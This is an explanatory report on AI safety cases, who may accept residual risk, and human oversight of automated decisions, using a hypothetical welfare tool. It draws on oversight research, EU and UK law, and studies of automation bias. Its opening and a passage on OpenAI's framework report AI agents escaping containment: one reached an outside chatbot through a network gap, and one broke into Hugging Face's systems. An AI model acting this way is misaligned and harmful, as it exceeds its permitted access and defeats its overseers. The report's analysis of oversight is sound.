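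OpenAI also tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Containment failed in practice on 20 September 2026, when an AI agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot, 日本時事新聞 reports. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. The monitoring worked, but it left hours of exposure that a list of safeguards would not have revealed. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

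Safety cases also have weaknesses. The organisation that writes one usually wants the project to go ahead, and it chooses which evidence to include. Outsiders need expertise and access to find what is missing. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Long argues that anyone who applies the method to advanced AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems about how such systems work.

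The welfare office has an easier task because it has 2,000 flags a year and an outcome for each. It can reasonably use a score to decide how closely to examine the tool, but it needs evidence about the remaining delays to decide whether they are acceptable.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

Long explains that a system counts as acceptably safe if using it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Somebody still has to decide which risks are unacceptable, and engineering evidence cannot settle that. Investigators can establish that 75 weeks of wrongful delay a month will remain, but whether the city may impose that delay on people who need the money depends on who has the authority to decide and on what grounds.

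Welfare applicants cannot choose whether to accept the tool's risk, as a patient can with an operation, because no other office pays the benefit. The managers who accept the risk will not lose payments themselves, and their budget may benefit from the tool.

AI companies face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026), but the advisory group and the board committee keep their roles in the November document. Everyone in this chain belongs to the company or its foundation, but the risk extends to outsiders. In July 2026, during an internal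 cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model escaped its containment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Outside experts can help with the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Some researchers consider their access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Wider access would help the assessors judge how much risk remains,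 but it would not give them authority to accept that risk for anyone else.

Consulting the people who bear the risk is a partial answer, but the Canadian questionnaire gives consultation at most 10 of its 77 mitigation points. The other measures are worth 67, so a department could pass the 61.6-point threshold without consulting anyone. The employment department consulted only other parts of government about its recalculation model.

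The deduction can also change who approves a system. If it lowers the system from Level IV to Level III, the department that wants to use the system decides whether it may operate, instead of the Treasury Board, partly because of that department's answers about its own safeguards. A safer rule would let mitigation points reduce the paperwork but still use the raw score to determine who gives approval.

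In the welfare office, the head of payments could propose the limit of 75 weeks a month, and the city council could approve or reject it in public after hearing from claimants. Councillors answer to voters, including some of the applicants, and they would have to defend a specific number. But most voters will never apply for the benefit, and a majority may be willing to let a small group wait for its money. So the council's approval could justify running the tool with some remaining errors, but not refusing to correct an error once an applicant had pointed it out.

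## Human oversight: what it is and what an overseer needs

Several of the welfare office's options depend on human oversight, in which a caseworker notices that a flag is wrong and clears it. Laws in many countries call for such oversight, often without explaining what the overseer has to do or what counts as doing it well.

### A definition in five parts

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology, computer science, philosophy and law to define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task to an adequate level. Organisations often distribute this work among several people, who monitor the system and intervene when their professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

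Oversight is "deliberate" when an organisation has assigned it to particular people and trained them for it. If a caseworker happens to notice an odd flag while looking for something else, the applicant benefits, but the office cannot rely on it happening again.

Oversight is distributed when, for example, a caseworker checks individual flags, a specialist reviews the borderline ones and the provider's engineers watch for changes in the tool's behaviour. Each of them may assume someone else is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers.

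Monitoring a system means comparing its behaviour with a benchmark, such as an error limit or a professional standard. Intervening means acting on the result by correcting an output, passing a case to someone else, stopping the system or having it retrained. A caseworker who sees that a tool has wrongly flagged a case but cannot release the payment can monitor the tool but not intervene.

Whether oversight is "effective" depends on its effect on harm, so opening every file on time is not enough to show it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, distinguishes effective oversight from "meaningful" oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Meaningful oversight is active involvement that improves decisions and goes beyond a formality. The two usually go together, but a careful review in week five could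 correct the decision too late for the person to pay the rent on time.

### Three layers and three aims

Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers. The table shows what these layers could look like in the welfare office.

| Layer | Overseer | What the overseer monitors | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Caseworker | One flagged application | Clear the flag before it delays a payment |
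| Systemic | Data analyst | Wrong flags in each group of applicants over several months | Have the provider retrain the tool, or propose a new payment rule |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether the office's use of the tool meets the law and the contract | Insist on retraining or suspend the tool |

The EDPS focuses on real-time oversight because it is the last chance to stop an output before it affects someone. However, a caseworker who reads one file at a time can hardly notice that people with irregular earnings receive three-fifths of the wrong flags. The analyst can see this, but only after months of delayed payments. The layers of oversight therefore need to exchange information. A caseworker who clears three similar flags in a week should have an easy way to tell the analyst, and should hear back what the analyst found.

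Real-time oversight isn't always possible. When many AI agents work together in quick succession, a person may be unable to follow what they are doing, let alone correct it. Before anyone starts using such agents, developers therefore have to limit what the agents can do.

Oversight can also have more or less ambitious aims. The most modest is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, the welfare tool could send an application with conflicting income records to a caseworker instead of scoring it. This works only if the system detects when it has reached those limits, and the EDPS warns that automated systems often don't.

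Errors are harder to detect because the tool gives no sign that anything is wrong. The caseworker has to notice that an ordinary-looking flag is mistaken and decide whether to override it.

The most ambitious aim is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. This requires the overseer to correct the system's mistakes and leave its good outputs alone. A caseworker who cleared all 2,000 flags would correct every wrong one but also clear the 500 right ones, leaving the office no better off than without the tool.

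### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed four conditions for effective oversight, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. This means an overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to see when it is wrong, be in a fit state to act, and want to do the job properly. Time and competence deserve separate attention because an organisation can easily assign someone to oversight without ensuring they have either.

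#### Power to change the outcome

Suppose a clerk has full formal authority to override the welfare tool but must justify every override in writing, while agreeing with it takes one click. If a justification takes 15 minutes, 500 overrides a year would take 125 hours, and a clerk with a backlog can avoid this work by agreeing. Written reasons do help a manager to spot careless or prejudiced overrides. A short note on every decision, whether or not the clerk agrees, would serve the same purpose without penalising disagreement. At four minutes each, notes on 2,000 decisions a year would take 133 hours, slightly more than the override justifications.

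Managers can also informally take away an overseer's power to override a system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the result. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

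Overseers of a whole system can be just as powerless. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

#### Knowledge to see that it is wrong

If a doctor's screen shows only an AI system's conclusion that a patient has no bleeding in the brain, the doctor is free to reject the conclusion but has no grounds for accepting or rejecting it. The scan and the patient's symptoms would provide independent evidence. An explanation of how the system reached its answer might also help, but it cannot replace the scan, because a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation.

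Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for signals, in which the relevant information must be available and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A doctor may have the scan but miss a faint shadow among dozens of images. A caseworker may notice that someone's earnings vary from month to month but mistake the effect of irregular shifts for a sign of fraud.

In some cases, overseers with all the facts could still disagree about whether an output is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a hiring system whose provider's fairness test requires each minority group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test, but an overseer might reasonably consider it fair because the numbers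 are so small. The provider's threshold doesn't settle the legal question, which depends on EU non-discrimination law.

#### Time and competence

Faas and colleagues asked people with expertise in psychology or computer science to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for the system's typical weaknesses or focused on borderline grades, which they found more satisfying. An overseer who cannot check everything needs a strategy like these, and the organisation should help choose it, since it determines which mistakes go unnoticed.

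In 2026 the EDPS followed its report with the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which includes a maximum workload for each shift and a requirement that overseers have no other tasks while they review decisions. The welfare office could plan its staffing and flagging around such a limit. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, a caseworker with six hours for reviewing can handle 18 flags a day. If 30 arrive, the office needs more caseworkers or fewer flags.

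An overseer's competence includes knowing the subject and how the system tends to fail. Since 2010, courts in the Basque Country have had access to a tool, originally for the police, that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and that some followed them uncritically. Experience with domestic violence cases would not by itself teach a judge what a score means.

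Competence can also fade. Caseworkers who have only ever reviewed the tool's flags lack the experience of assessing applications from scratch, which their predecessors could draw on when the tool made a mistake. The EDPS checklist therefore recommends periodically testing how overseers decide without the system's help.

#### The will to act

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients reported and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS, they had in theory the power and understanding to override the system, but management put the volume of notices ahead of accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review. Solving this problem would have required management to change the targets rather than provide more training.

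Even willing overseers find it hard to stay alert when they have little to do. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on a phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's distraction but also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure the driver was paying attention. Reviewing one flag after another in an office is less immediately dangerous but can be just as monotonous. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, contact with other overseers and a sense that their work was useful.

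### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the 2026 amendments postponed these duties for uses such as welfare and hiring but left the oversight requirement unchanged.

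This division of work matches the causes of automation bias poorly. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, all of which affect how readily people defer to a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to the extent that they control the causes. They also reject the reading that a provider can make overseers "aware" with just a paragraph in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

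Enforcement would be difficult under either reading. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since the overseer may simply have made a mistake. Regulators would need a series of decisions and probably an expert to interpret them. Time stamps could help, for example by showing that a caseworker approved 40 flags in ten minutes. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues more broadly that EU law neglects the quality of human oversight.

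#### "Solely automated" decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it.

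A decision is "solely" automated when no human intervenes meaningfully, as the Dutch data protection authority explains in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document. The decision is still solely automated if someone clicks "approve" without looking. Under the authority's final guidance, human assessors should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

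The welfare office currently stops payment as soon as the tool flags an application. Nobody decides each case individually, and losing six weeks' income is surely significant for many households, so Article 22 probably applies. The office would then need one of the exceptions, most likely a law that authorises the practice and protects applicants. The article would not normally apply if a caseworker made a real decision before the payment stopped.

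In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. If the Court had agreed, Article 22 might not have covered SCHUFA, and the applicant would have had to ask for an explanation from a lender that did not know how the score worked.

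By the same reasoning, the welfare tool's score could count as the decision even if a caseworker signed off every flag. The Court did not specify how often people must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, but a rate that high could mean either that officers deferred to the system or that it was usually right. The EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as though it were deciding by itself if people rely heavily on its recommendations, and to organise the oversight accordingly, though this is not an interpretation of the law.

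#### Involvement and intervention in the UK

The UK amended its version of these rules in 2025. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision. If it is meaningful, the decision isn't solely automated, so the special rules don't apply. Human intervention comes after a solely automated decision, when the affected person asks for someone to review it.

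A review counts as intervention only if the affected person can start it, so even thorough spot checks do not qualify. The reviewer needs the data the system used, any new evidence the person offers and the authority to change the decision.

Intervention can easily come too late for a welfare applicant. Under the ICO's draft, an organisation must respond to a request without undue delay and within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. An applicant who asked for a review on the day the payment stopped and waited a full month would shorten the six-week delay by less than two weeks. With an extension, the investigation might finish before the review. Involving a caseworker before the payment stops would protect the applicant better, provided the caseworker has the time and information to decide.

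#### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, but it is more specific than the legislation. Its questions cover whether an overseer's job description explicitly allows overrides, and whether overseers can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a wider problem. Under the checklist, at least two people should independently review each case where a decision has legal effects, with a procedure for resolving disagreements. After a failure, the organisation should look for the underlying cause rather than someone to blame.

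It also limits how far oversight can make up for poor design. A system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is poorly designed and should not be put into use until its developers have dealt with the risk.

### Ben Green's argument

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, University of Michigan researcher Ben Green (2022) questions whether these rules should include oversight. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and papers on two controversial families of risk assessment tools. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 require human input to be "meaningful".

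Governments know that algorithms can be inaccurate, biased or too rigid for individual circumstances, so human oversight policies permit them on the condition that a person can step in. This protects the public only if people can do what the policies expect of them.

Green argues that human overseers mostly can't do what oversight policies expect of them. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Giving overseers discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people tend to accept wrong recommendations and reject sound ones. Policies that call for meaningful oversight generally expect the overseer to be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. But according to Green, freedom to disagree often makes decisions worse, explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and automation bias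 persists even after training.

If this is right, the policies leave the harm in place while removing an objection to the system. Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to consult it when sentencing, so long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning incoherent, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

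The policies also shift blame towards the overseer. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated more carefully, but the police leadership and the companies had chosen to use such an unreliable system. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

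Green concludes that governments must stop relying on human oversight as protection against harmful algorithms. He also opposes letting the algorithms run unsupervised, which could be worse.

### Replies, and a proposal to test oversight first

Much of the oversight in these studies was arguably badly designed. Green accepts that better design could help, but says how much it would help is an open empirical question. Promising techniques include having people record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's, giving them information instead of a recommendation, and requiring written reasons for overrides.

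He doubts that design can solve the whole problem, partly because of a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, and then ask people to check the machine, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

How far this paradox applies depends on what the overseer knows. A caseworker who has only the form that the welfare tool uses may have little to add. But a caseworker who can phone the applicant and ask for a payslip can get evidence that the tool lacks, and can discover that the earnings were correct without being better at prediction. The paradox is therefore a stronger objection to oversight in which people only recheck the tool's own data.

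Another reply is that Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement about a specific output, which corresponds to the real-time layer. His evidence therefore has little bearing on an analyst who compares error rates over six months or a compliance officer who can suspend the tool.

Neither reply answers the point about blame. Even if caseworkers caught most wrong flags, managers could still hold them responsible for the rest. Perfect oversight also cannot justify a system whose purpose is wrong. If a city should not track protesters at all, catching every mistaken identification would only make the tracking more accurate.

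Green's proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages. In the first, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If it wanted people to oversee the algorithm, it would have to show by experiment that they can, ideally first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. It would also need a plan for monitoring them after launch. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the council's consent.

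The welfare office would have to separate two decisions that it now treats as one. Choosing which applications to check requires fairly little discretion. Even a tool that is wrong three times in four might be used for this, if trials showed that it helped. Stopping a family's income during the check requires much more judgement about individual circumstances. Because the tool is so unreliable, Green's scheme would leave that decision entirely to people.

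The proposal would take time and money, and a trial could give too favourable a picture because caseworkers may read more carefully when they know researchers are watching than they would on a busy day. Even so, a trial would give the office an estimate to plan with, which it doesn't have now.

### Reviewing 2,000 flags

Suppose the welfare office runs such a trial. It finds that caseworkers clear 30% of the wrong flags but also mistakenly clear 10% of the right ones. Over a year, the results would be:

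| | Before review | Cleared | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 1,500 | 450 | 1,050 |
| Right flags | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| All flags | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Share that are right | 25% | 10% | 30% |

Caseworkers would be right about nine in ten of the flags they cleared. Yet only 30% of the remaining flags would be right, up from 25%, so seven in ten of the applicants still under investigation would have submitted correct applications. For even half of the remaining flags to be right, caseworkers would have to clear 70% of all the wrong flags.

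The review would still help. If it took place in the first week, 450 applicants would wait one week instead of six, and the total wrongful delay would fall from 9,000 weeks to 6,750. It would also cause the office to miss 50 real errors.

At 20 minutes each, reviewing 2,000 flags would take 667 hours, or about 18 weeks of full-time work for one person. At five minutes each, it would take 167 hours. A manager might prefer the shorter review, particularly if the office judged reviews by productivity. If the shorter review cleared only 10% of the wrong flags, it would clear 150, or 0.9 per hour, compared with 0.7 per hour for the longer review. But 300 more applicants would each wait an extra five weeks. The office would save 500 hours of staff time, while applicants would wait 1,500 more weeks in total, or three weeks for every hour saved.

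With the longer review, overseers would change or reject 25% of the tool's outputs. It is difficult to judge the review from this override rate. In some of the guidance Green surveyed, a very low rate is a sign that the decision is really automated, while in the EDPS checklist, frequent intervention is a sign of a bad system. Here the tool is so inaccurate that a perfect overseer would reject 75% of its flags. Pressing caseworkers to override more often might bring them closer to 75%, but they might also reject more correct flags. By the checklist's standard, the office should not be using the tool in its present form.

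Spending more time on flags would not help with the 18,000 applications the tool never flagged. Some may contain errors, including ones that leave applicants with less money than the office owes them. Caseworkers would have to read a random sample of these applications to find out how common such errors are. Reading 300 at 20 minutes each would take another 100 hours.

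## Evidence on whether overseers catch errors

In the welfare office's hypothetical trial, caseworkers cleared 30% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones. Researchers have tried to measure such rates among real recruiters, bankers, doctors and programmers. Some of these overseers accepted almost every suggestion the machine made, while others ignored good advice.

Part of the difference comes from how researchers measure oversight. In an experiment, they know which outputs are wrong, often because they planted the errors, so they can count how many the participants catch. But the participants' mistakes have no real consequences when, for example, the patients they assess are invented. Records from working systems show what people do when their decisions affect others, but often nobody knows which decisions were right. For example, a company that rejects a job applicant never finds out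 how well that person would have done the job.

### The Joint Research Centre study

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

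The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results. The "fair" models used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men and Germans.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 decided alone, 474 saw advice from a fair AI and 477 saw advice from a discriminatory one. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had and warned the second that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Recruiters earned money for each sum their chosen applicant had solved, and bankers earned what their chosen borrower had repaid, so both had a reason to choose well.

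They hardly followed either AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked its favourite only about 55% of the time, and tossing a coin would have given 50%. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. This cost them money:

| | Bankers: average repaid on a loan of 100 | Recruiters: average sums solved |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
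| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| The fair AI's own choices | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Professionals with the discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| The discriminatory AI's own choices | 119.8 | 64.8 |

The professionals who worked without AI did no better than chance. The AI's lead is probably exaggerated because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

The AI's influence was weak, but it changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans. With the discriminatory AI, the preference shifted from women to men, mainly among male professionals, and Italian applicants lost out more than before. The overseers therefore let through some of the AI's bias and added some of their own. *Understanding the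 Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that the main problem was aversion to algorithms, not automation bias.

Participants rated the fair and the discriminatory AI as equally fair, although they knew which one they had. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than the other participants. An organisation that surveys its overseers about how carefully they check may therefore learn very little.

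Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest one reason they did not resist the biased advice. They saw their job as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but if they are widespread, a mitigation plan that relies on recruiters to correct a biased tool also depends on the employer wanting the correction. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

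The professionals in the experiment saw exactly the same facts about each applicant as the AI did, so they could not discover that it had made a mistake about a particular person. This limits how far the results apply to the welfare office, because a caseworker who can ask for a payslip is better able to find such mistakes.

### When doctors receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

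Those suggestions came from the researchers, who chose an error rate of 30%. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, instead used a working system that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical sources. In their study, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw the system's answers and sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 answers, they changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

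An average like this combines two abilities that an overseer needs: accepting the system's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. The physicians accepted the system's answer in 64% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and rejected it in 65% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right. So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they gave up about a third of their correct answers when the system gave a wrong one.

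When physicians thought none of the cited sources supported the system's wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so some questions may have been confusing enough to mislead both the system and the physician. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone who hopes citations will help overseers catch errors.

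*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined cases with and without AI. By the strictest definition, they adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. But that total includes the many observations in which there was no AI error to adopt. In the skin disease study, physicians abandoned a correct answer for the system's wrong one 17 times, which is 2.3% of all 736 decisions but 35% of the 48 decisions in which it could have happened. The percentage of all decisions indicates how much harm to expect from a system at its present error rate, but the percentage of decisions in which the overseer could have been misled is the one to use when deciding how much protection overseers provide.

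Medical students also have trouble noticing when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate with AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so a high rating indicated that the AI had changed a student's mind, but not whether the change was an improvement.

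### Do people and AI do better together?

Early research on people working with AI was discouraging. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. The Joint Research Centre's result fits this pattern.

Early trials with doctors had similar results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave physicians access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Their diagnostic reasoning was not significantly better than that of physicians using conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews later trials and reports better results. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a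 2026 trial, physicians improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. Physicians using AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in any of these trials.

In newer work, unlike in earlier work, AI often improves people's decisions, but people still do not reliably improve the AI's. Even the benefit to people is not settled. A 2026 meta-analysis cited in *From model failure to system harm* found possible benefits from combining people with language models, but these depended on the task and remained very uncertain.

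The skin disease study suggests that physicians using the system would have scored higher by copying its every answer. The system was right about 88% of the time on the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources, while physicians using it scored 83% across the whole study. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of questions.

That is not a reason to remove them, because an average treats all mistakes alike, and a physician who makes several small errors but catches a dangerous one may be worth having. The right comparison also depends on the alternative. The welfare office should compare caseworkers using the tool with the tool alone if it would otherwise let the tool stop payments automatically, or with unaided caseworkers if it would otherwise have no tool. A study that makes only one of these comparisons cannot settle both questions.

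### Loss of skill

Overseers may also get worse at the underlying task once a machine helps them with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which they examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked at how the doctors did in examinations without AI after clinics had introduced it to highlight possible growths.

HMP Global Learning Network reports results from 795 examinations before the clinics adopted AI and 648 afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this decline is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the decline could be slight or severe. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

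This was an observational study, and something else might have changed between the two periods. It also measured how well doctors found growths, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes. But a doctor who overlooks more growths unaided will probably also overlook more of those that the AI misses. If so, the catch rate an organisation measures at launch could be higher than the actual rate a year later.

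### Attempts to make overseers more careful

Many organisations respond to automation bias by reminding people that they are responsible for the final decision. *Check the box! (2023)*, an experiment from the University of Graz in Austria, tested such reminders with participants who selected job applicants using an AI dashboard. Some received general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some read that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers also varied how much the dashboard summarised the data.

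Participants who had read about possible errors checked the information more thoroughly. Reminding participants about responsibility had no such effect, which surprised the researchers. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this was a correlation, and conscientious people may both check more and choose better.

Older studies with flight simulators had suggested that responsibility does help, so the effect may depend on the setting or on how people experience responsibility, such as whether they read a sentence about it or have to justify a decision to someone. Two-person crews in such studies were just as prone to automation bias as people working alone. That finding may not apply to the two reviewers in the EDPS checklist, who work independently.

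Training can also include practice with a system that visibly fails. In several experiments on controlling industrial processes, people trained this way later relied less on the machine. This helps only if they become more sceptical of its wrong outputs in particular, because people who distrust everything will also reject correct outputs.

A more recent remedy is to flag for the overseer which outputs to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this remedy with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each physician worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and in three cases the advice contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic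 light for each case. The traffic light was based on ratings from three language models from different companies or families.

The physicians who saw the traffic-light signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but half of the advice in the trial was wrong, so the benefit could be smaller where errors are rare. The models behind the signals can also make the same mistake as ChatGPT, in which case the physician sees a green light next to a wrong answer.

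Showing people why the AI reached its conclusion has been less effective. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the AI advising them had a systematic bias. Showing them explanations in the form of images made no significant difference to that loss.

### What records from working systems can show

Records from daily work are not affected by the extra care that people may take in a trial. Most of the available records are worrying, but they are harder to interpret than trial results.

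Advisers in Poland's job centres changed fewer than one of the algorithm's results in a hundred, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group. Like the 95% rate at which Spanish police followed VioGén, this figure does not settle how careful the overseers were, because an override rate depends on three things at once:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those that overseers reject) + (share of outputs that are right × share of those that overseers reject)

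Suppose three offices each have an override rate of 5%:

| | Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, perfect overseers | 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Bad tool, inattentive overseers | 50% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
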